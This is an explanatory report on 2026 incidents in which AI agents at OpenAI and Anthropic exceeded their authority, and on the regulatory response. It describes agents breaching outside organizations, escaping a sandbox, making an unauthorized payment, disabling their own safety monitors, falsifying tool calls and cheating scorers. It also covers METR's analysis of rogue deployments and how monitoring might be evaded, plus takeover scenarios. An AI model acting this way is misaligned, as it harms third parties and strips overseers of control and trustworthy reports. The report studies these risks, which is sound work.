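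These targets add up to about an hour. At Hugging Face, a response within an hour would have come too late to keep the stolen credentials off the message board, but more than ten hours before the first command. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is an easy test of it. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run.

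The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after these changes, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, detection had improved from days to minutes, but containment took about twice as long as the new targets allow.

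OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its released products, which it had switched off to measure what its models could do, would have caught the activity in July. Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym responses as unsafe, and in preliminary tests, its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also cites a preliminary finding that such behavior dropped a hundredfold under a released product's harness.

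The claim is probably true of the most blatant actions, but it is weaker evidence about the early warnings, because OpenAI's automated reviewer examines actions that need extra permission, and agents built the first message board with a credential they were supposed to have. The filters would also have prevented the test from working, so OpenAI can't always turn them on when it measures dangerous capabilities, and it needs containment that works when they are off.

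### Other incidents

Outsiders sometimes noticed OpenAI's agents first. SiliconANGLE describes agents that began editing a wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed them in June and started deleting their pages, and the agents responded by creating backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, 29 days after it had begun. OpenAI later said it had historically treated such behavior largely as a research question. That could explain some of the slow response in other cases, because findings intended for a research publication aren't usually treated as urgent.

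In September, OpenAI introduced a public reporting system with six initial cases, which it described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The list had grown to 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the 19 took place in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

In one case, an agent found the details of a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used the wallet to make an unauthorized payment on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later. In another case, an agent bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader did not consistently flag this. In both cases, the agent's reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, so a monitor that read the reasoning might have caught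 the action within minutes.

Anthropic's cases began with a mistake by people. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists four tests in which models had internet access by accident:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It copied data about users and erased some records.
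- A research model that Anthropic uses internally broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its test, then stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

At least one of these models may have believed it was following instructions, so the cases are weaker evidence that agents deliberately exceed their authority. They still show how long an incident can stay out of public view. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July.

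On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent wrote them after its context (the text it was working from) was reset, but it never ran them or sent an email. OpenAI suspects that training the model to resist malicious instructions caused this, but isn't sure.

| Case | Start | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
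|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki edits (OpenAI) | 24 May | June, by a moderator | 22 June | — |
| Government health data (OpenAI) | June | Probably August or September | — | Mid-October |
| Wallet payment (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | — | Mid-October |
| First three test incidents (Anthropic) | April or later | — | — | 30 July |
| Fourth test incident (Anthropic) | — | — | — | By September |
| Escape during training (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes, allegedly | About two hours later, allegedly | By 25 September |
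| Email scripts (OpenAI) | A few weeks before disclosure | — | Agent never ran them | 18 November |

A dash marks a date that these accounts don't give. Companies tend to publish when an incident happened and what the agent did, but less often when someone first saw a warning or when the agent lost its access. Without those dates, readers can't tell whether a long delay came from poor monitoring or a decision to wait.

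Delays appear shorter in the recent cases. OpenAI's mid-October list included a 6 October attempt by an automated grader to submit fraudulent reports, so disclosure took at most ten days. Better monitoring may be part of the reason, but any October incident on a list published in October must have had a short delay, and cases that take months to discover will appear later.

### What the incident counts measure

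The complaint attributes 27 public reports of lost control to OpenAI by mid-November but says the company told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. These figures are compatible because one incident can affect several organizations.

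The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, tracks reports of such incidents across the industry. According to Hindustan Times, it recorded 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. That was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The number of reports can rise because agents misbehave more, more people use agents, or more people look for problems and publish them. The disclosures by Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic came during those 30 days and probably encouraged others to check their own records.

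Long detection delays also make the count incomplete. The wallet payment happened on 26 June, but the August figure could not have included it because OpenAI didn't discover it until September.

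## How fast laws and regulators respond

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping agents that were attacking the company's own systems. Governments work much more slowly. Officials have to learn of a problem, investigate it, agree on a rule, put it into effect and enforce it, and companies can usually keep running their agents in the meantime.

| Step | Example | Duration |
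|---|---|---|
| Learning | Deadline for developers' incident reports in California | 15 days after discovery |
| Learning | The same deadline in New York and Illinois from 2027 | 72 hours |
| Investigating | OpenAI's disclosure of its role to the outside investigators' report | 5 weeks |
| Agreeing | California's SB 53, from proposal to signature | 9 months |
| Agreeing | The EU's delay of its high-risk rules, from proposal to signature | 7½ months |
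| Bringing into force | SB 53, from signature to effect | 3 months |
| Bringing into force | Illinois's SB 315, from signature to the start of audits | 18 months |
| Bringing into force | EU AI Act, from entry into force to the first high-risk duties | 40 months |
| Enforcing | OpenAI's disclosure to California's lawsuit | 4 months |

Agreeing on a rule isn't always the slowest step. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, and the whole legislature had adopted it by 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July. In California, AGORA's *California SB 53* dates the proposal to 7 January 2025 and the signature to 29 September. But according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), lawmakers there had already spent 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

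In the EU, rules can take years to apply after they are agreed. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act, including later dates for those duties. The EU's Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the change was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites late technical standards and guidance, and member states' delays in setting up supervising authorities.

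### What developers have to report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of New York's RAISE Act, a developer has 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

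These deadlines run from discovery, so the time a company takes to detect an incident adds to the government's wait. OpenAI took at least 67 days to discover that an agent had made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. If the laws had covered that payment, the deadline for reporting it would have fallen at least 82 days after the payment in California and at least 70 days after it in New York.

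The laws almost certainly don't cover it, because all three define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. It must be one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
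- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. This seems right for the first three categories, since no account of the attack mentions an injury and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth category, which covers deception, is less clear. Agents tried to fool a scorer they believed was checking their work, and some falsified tool calls. The exception for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research organization,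 considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any of the three laws' reporting duties.

The deadline could have mattered under a broader definition, such as one that covered an agent's gaining administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI's responders investigated an alert about such access on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before any agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when agents already had high-level access to several clusters. Even the earlier report would have helped only if OpenAI had recognized what it was seeing and an official had understood the report and acted on it.

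The public would wait much longer, because all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

### Which provisions reach agents

The three state laws regulate companies that train "frontier models" (models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) and set no rules for agents as such. Most of the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A company that makes a harness but trains no frontier model has no duties under these laws, and neither does the bakery that uses the harness.

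However, the definition of catastrophic risk clearly has agents in mind. It includes a model that carries out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. The harm must still come from a single incident, so a thousand unrelated thefts of $1 million each would fall below the threshold. (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York's threshold as 100 people, but the text of the amended New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has 50, like the others.)

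The provisions on internal use are probably the most relevant to what happened in 2026, because OpenAI's agents were running in tests and one of their two models was unreleased. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only 69 days passed between the first message on the agents' message board and OpenAI's containment of the attack, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

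Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. The Act limits the audit to one section, which contains the framework and transparency duties but not the duty to report incidents, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act in general. An auditor would still examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that. This might reveal the kind of communication failure that kept OpenAI's incident leaders from learning about the message board in May, though probably long after it happened.

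Penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a missed report. OpenAI takes in that much every seven and a half minutes, based on the $70 billion in annual recurring revenue that Axios reported. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties in all three states apply only to large ones.

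Enforcement also depends on each state's attorney general. Forty days after SB 53 took effect, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The EU's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants would have to keep automatic logs and let a person stop it, but a general coding agent would not. Separate EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant to the 2026 incidents and are unaffected by the change of dates for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity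 breach. But the Commission could not fine anyone under the EU rules for these models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Four doublings before the EU's rules apply

From 27 July 2026, when the EU's delay took effect, to 2 December 2027 is 493 days, or about 16 months. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, horizons will double four times before the first high-risk duties apply, which makes them 16 times as long. The general formula for a doubling time of *d* days is

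growth = 2^(493/*d*)

The result is very sensitive to *d*. METR's January data gave three different doubling times, depending on the starting year.

| Doubling time | Doublings by 2 December 2027 | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 5.5 | 47 times |
| 4 months | 4 | 16 times |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 3.8 | 14 times |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 2.5 | 6 times |

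If we start from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, the table implies horizons of between 2 and 19 working weeks by December 2027, with a middle estimate of about 6 weeks. The true uncertainty is wider, because the trend could slow down or speed up and the starting point is in doubt, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. Agents also do much worse on OpenAI's research tasks than on METR's, so a six-week horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't mean that companies could leave agents alone on six-week projects.

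A requirement to keep logs or provide an off-switch still applies as agents improve, so the rules won't necessarily be 16 times too weak. Numerical thresholds are more likely to become outdated, because a developer may eventually train a dangerous agent with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to such definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

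### When governments and companies moved quickly

Governments can act within weeks or even days. In *OpenAI's rogue AI agent signals new phase in cybersecurity risks*, Das and Aryan report that in June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had published its safety report on the two models on 9 June, so the restriction came within about three weeks. Das and Aryan don't say which legal power the government used, but they report that Indian developers, security firms and other companies had begun building products on the models and suddenly lost access.

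Emergency powers in other industries work even faster. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day. It could do so because every airliner needs its approval to fly and it knew which aircraft had the same design. By contrast, the reporting provisions in California, New York and Illinois don't let officials order an AI developer to stop a run, even after they receive an alarming report.

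Companies can stop their own agents without a new law. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause within five days, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

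These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, so they are decent evidence that voluntary action can be more than talk. But each pause followed an incident, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls such policies "performative restraint" and compares them to the March 2023 open letter, which sought a pause in AI development that did not happen. The criticism seems fair, though it may underrate the pauses of August and September, which did happen. The commentary also concedes that much of what outsiders know about the July attack comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure.

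The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also asked for tougher rules after the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53. On 4 September, SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Both requests make sense if OpenAI and the lawmakers expect new legislation to take a year or more.

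### Inquiries, pledges and standards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official confirmed this on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. An inquiry can force companies to hand over documents, but it doesn't by itself change what they may do with agents.

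METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, but outside researchers can't compel anyone to cooperate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and tools for searching the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish basic facts. The August investigation at OpenAI lasted six working days, and the investigators had no access to the main model. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so investigators would also have to choose which cases to investigate fully.

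On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord took far less time than any law in the table of steps, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois's audits will start later but carry penalties.

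Also in September, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister announced *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to Hindustan Times, it asks for international standards, mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on releasing systems that fail. The declaration has no legal force until countries pass their own laws. A ban on release also wouldn't have prevented the July attack, which happened during pre-release testing. Draft guidance from India's central bank in June addresses this problem more directly. Banks and other regulated firms would classify models by their autonomy and the actions they can take, and would have to be able to suspend or deactivate them, including with a kill switch.

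The EU's delay shows that a law can stall without technical standards. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Part of NIST's work concerns how an agent identifies itself and proves what its owner has authorized, which Reid and colleagues consider missing infrastructure. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so companies could adopt them quickly or ignore them.

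### What stock markets did about fast machines

Stock exchanges faced a similar mismatch in speed more than a decade earlier, in what became known as the Flash Crash. At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Other automated traders bought them and quickly resold them, and within minutes prices were collapsing across the US market. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% from the previous day's close before recovering most of the loss, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. The decline in futures ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, triggered at 2:45:28, paused trading in the contract for five seconds, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the derivatives regulator. Market-wide trading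 halts were introduced after the 1987 crash, but they did not trigger because the fall was smaller than their 10% threshold.

The SEC approved a first remedy 35 days after the flash crash of May 2010. Exchanges would stop trading a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC and CFTC took almost five months to publish their joint report on the crash. In May 2012, the SEC approved a better system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. It began operating in April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

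In the days before 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large trading firm, installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened that day, the eighth server began running old code that sent orders without stopping, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, 97 internal emails sent before the market opened referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. The order also says that staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers. Trading halts respond to prices, so they did little to stop one firm from building up enormous positions. Another rule already required brokers like Knight to have automatic controls on their orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating that rule, more than 14 months after the loss.

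This has much in common with what happened at OpenAI in the summer. In both cases, software acted faster than people could work out what was happening, and staff had received warnings they didn't understand. The market precedents also suggest that regulators could reasonably adopt a crude automatic stop within weeks, then spend years improving it. Slow rule-making is much less worrying if the resulting rule can trigger a stop within seconds.

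But a stock exchange has advantages that people overseeing agents lack. It receives every order for the shares it trades and can refuse the next one. A 10% price fall in five minutes is also an unambiguous trigger, whereas an agent's use of a stolen password may look exactly like an employee's login. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a credential that an agent has posted to its accomplices. And OpenAI's agents looked for a way around the controls within a day of getting a rebuilt Artifactory, whereas Knight's software did not look for one.

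The closest equivalent to an exchange is probably the company that runs the model. An agent that uses a commercial model needs a new response from the company's servers at every step, so the company can stop all such agents at once, whichever systems they have reached. A regulator could require the company to do this automatically, for example when many agents begin using credentials that nobody issued to them. This would not work for agents that run openly published models on rented machines, because no single company handles all their model calls.

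## Whether an agent could keep control of what it takes

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could still switch them off. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems. Their weights kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI only had to work out which runs to end.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI was arguably in that situation for part of July, then regained control. Agents would have to do much more to cause a lasting loss of control.

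### From a brief breach to a lasting one

Suppose the agent building the bakery's website uses a stray access key to run programs on another customer's server. For this to become a lasting loss of control, the agent would have to stay unnoticed, or keep some access after the hosting company found out. It would then have to gain accounts and machines faster than people took them away, and use them to do far more harm than running up a bill.

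| Step | What it takes | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Start unauthorized activity | A working credential or loose permissions | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| Stay unnoticed or survive discovery | Few telltale mistakes, or access that outlasts an investigation | Agents lasted for weeks, largely because staff misjudged warnings |
| Gain resources faster than people remove them | A steady supply of accounts, machines or money | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
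| Cause large harm | Access to something critical and time to use it | Agents copied code and read secrets, with no reported injuries |

The chance of a lasting and harmful loss is the product of four factors, each of which assumes that the agent has completed the steps before it:

P(all four) = P(start) × P(survive | start) × P(grow | survive) × P(harm | grow)

The incidents of 2026 are mostly evidence about the first factor, and they are only weak evidence about the others if starting is easy. Suppose one model in ten could outlast a serious investigation, and that these models break into something in 90% of tests while the other models do so in 60%. Seeing a model break in would then raise the chance that it is one of the capable ones from 10% to only 14%. If the other models broke in in just 5% of tests, the chance would rise to 67%.

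Staying unnoticed also gets harder the more an agent does. If each action has a 1% chance of alerting someone, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 actions unnoticed and about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack covers about 17,600 actions. To have an even chance of completing that many unnoticed, an agent would need a risk per action of about one in 25,000.

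This calculation probably underestimates the agent's chances, since a monitor that overlooks one action will often overlook every similar one. People may also notice an agent without stopping it, as OpenAI's responders did in June. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes its 2025 exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI company, which showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. An agent might therefore survive for a while after people discover it, even if it isn't good at doing so.

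### What METR found inside four companies

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The July attack doesn't clearly qualify, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew its tests were running. A rogue deployment would be harder to end, since the company wouldn't have a list of the runs.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside AI companies could start one and how well it would withstand the company's defenses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies could not veto.

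The companies had other ways to influence what the public learned. Any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information. They could redact or anonymize nonpublic details, and METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't defend well and that mattered little to the assessment. Its website says it takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts access and tokens from the companies. These arrangements would tend to make the companies look safer, so the worrying findings are probably more reliable than the reassuring ones, except where METR tested the models itself.

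METR organized its evidence by motive, opportunity and means. The motive was mostly reward hacking. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made the task hard enough. Another task required the agent to use GPT-3.5, but the account it had received was out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the output, so it used a free model it found online instead.

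80,000 Hours considers such limits on computing power the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. This motive is much narrower than wanting to escape, because a model that needs extra computing power for one task has no obvious reason to keep it afterwards. The 80% figure also comes from an extreme case, and developers report much lower rates of cheating across ordinary tasks.

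David Rein, a researcher from METR, spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was a malicious Claude, to study what opportunities it would have. Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee they work for, and he found that such an agent might obtain enough computing power to run roughly one copy of a frontier model. Outside researchers found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring and later, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in OpenAI's. Both companies have been fixing them. Stealing a model's weights would be harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them. As of May, Google planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

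Rein thought Anthropic could easily miss any particular rogue action. But an agent needs many actions to achieve anything significant, and he estimated the company would catch the agent within days, or weeks at most. Staff would then find and reverse most of what it had done.

The models' abilities were uneven. They could take about as much computing power as their user could, run more agents on it, and hide this from a casual look. The best ones completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. But they were bad at planning how to stay hidden. Rein collected 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and the best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. Someone guessing at random would get between 11 and 21 of the 32 right about 95% of the time, so the test can rule out strong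 ability but not a slight one.

Agents also did badly at acquiring money. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, and was told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to the full report, quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours omits "plausibly" from its summary, but the word matters because METR combined separate evidence on means, motive and opportunity. An agent that can do each part of a rogue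 deployment might still fail to do them all in one run.

### What has changed since March

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of late November, it does not appear to have published a second report. It has since studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, the eight months since the pilot ended would equal about sixteen months of progress at the old rate.

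METR's November update on time horizons found that models were still weaker at judgment than at coding, and poor judgment held back the agents in the pilot. Worryingly, however, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had disabled or weakened the tools meant to monitor them, and it couldn't yet explain why, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

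### Agents outside the companies

A rogue agent inside an AI company has plenty of computing power nearby, but the company owns all of it. An agent that has copied its weights elsewhere, or that runs an open model, has to pay for its machines, but no single owner can switch it off. METR examined the second case in an earlier analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents.

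Suppose 100 copies of an agent run with 100 different hosts, and each host independently has a 90% chance of removing its copy within a month. On average, ten copies survive, and the chance that the hosts remove all of them is about one in 38,000. The hosts would be much more likely to remove every copy if the copies shared a weakness. If all 100 paid from the same wallet, for example, one discovery could expose the whole group.

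To grow in number, the ten remaining copies would still have to earn enough to replace the others, and nobody has shown that agents can reliably do that outside a simulation. METR chose not to prioritize a separate test threshold for rogue replication and focused on general abilities such as adapting to new circumstances. This seems reasonable, since a copy that can't adapt when a host bans it won't last long. But the decision was about what to test first and doesn't show that replication is impossible.

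### What the July attack is a warning of

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the attack was a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical public case was a single agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass, whereas in July hundreds of agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any individual run. Cotra, speaking for herself, argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment inside an AI company. In August she thought they would probably be able to set one up within six months.

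In Cotra's scenario, the deployment would weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models as the company built them. As the company delegated more work, the agents could gain control of its operations and its development of later models. By then, governments and militaries might depend on the same AI systems. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a takeover, but nobody has a way to measure that.

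Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, interpret the same attack differently. They think it would have been prevented by known methods of control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if its aims are bad, such as sandboxes, narrow credentials and monitoring. They also argue that the attack supports their continuity hypothesis, because agents' bad behavior became public, and people reacted strongly, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding what they had done. If that pattern holds, companies will have time to improve their controls before they face much more dangerous agents.

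Cotra answers that the July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and weren't trying very hard to hide from human investigators. Their clumsiness is therefore weak evidence of how well they could have hidden. This is a good reply for July, but it doesn't explain METR's spring tests, in which models also did badly at choosing ways to avoid detection. Those models were older, so repeating the tests on newer ones would help settle the disagreement.

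Public incidents are also a biased sample for judging agents, because they exclude any agent that hid successfully. If agents were gradually getting better at hiding, investigators should be finding more cases late or by accident. OpenAI discovered several cases months afterwards, but it had monitored agents poorly at the time, so the delays don't show that the agents were good at hiding.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how fast abilities could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. These concessions are important because controls only work if companies install them. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they also want governance standards for AI companies and more research on control. They are cautiously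 optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments make these investments.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI spreads slowly, because businesses have to build products, reorganize their work and deal with regulation before a new ability has much economic effect. But they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. A rogue agent wouldn't either. Against attackers, they rely on resilience, which means strengthening defenses across society so that one failure does less damage. That would make the last step, causing large harm, more difficult even if agents had already completed the others. Adoption also isn't slow at the AI companies themselves, where METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's role in research.

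An essay in Social Europe argues that the July agents were not rebelling. It defines agency as the ability to originate one's own goals, and argues that the agents lacked it because they kept pursuing tasks that were impossible as instructed. According to the essay, a system with its own goals would have refused the tasks or broken out to be free.

The facts hardest to reconcile with this view are that some agents gave up their own runs to help others, and a few refused to take part on what they called ethical grounds. The essay replies that the models had been trained to cooperate, and that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which looks like random variation. This is fairly convincing for the refusals but less so for the sacrifices, because an agent that abandons its task to help others isn't simply obeying its assignment. If training taught it to do that, it acquired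 an aim that nobody gave it for the test.

The author agrees that a tool with no goals of its own could still cause a catastrophe, and calls for better control. Agency therefore matters mainly for what happens after a task ends. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no use for stolen accounts afterward. But habits from training can persist after each run ends, and when OpenAI reopened its package store in July, the agents had a new message board within about a day.

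According to The Indian Express, a stronger claim about loss of control would need evidence that agents pursue their own aims, resist being shut down, or repeatedly defeat serious safeguards. The last is probably the easiest to test, because testers don't have to determine the agents' aims.

At a conference in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how people could "retain power forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves. He considers the July attack a significant loss of control and thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets. OpenAI did eventually regain control, but Russell's use of "forever" suggests he would say that recovering from today's agents doesn't show that people could recover from much stronger ones.

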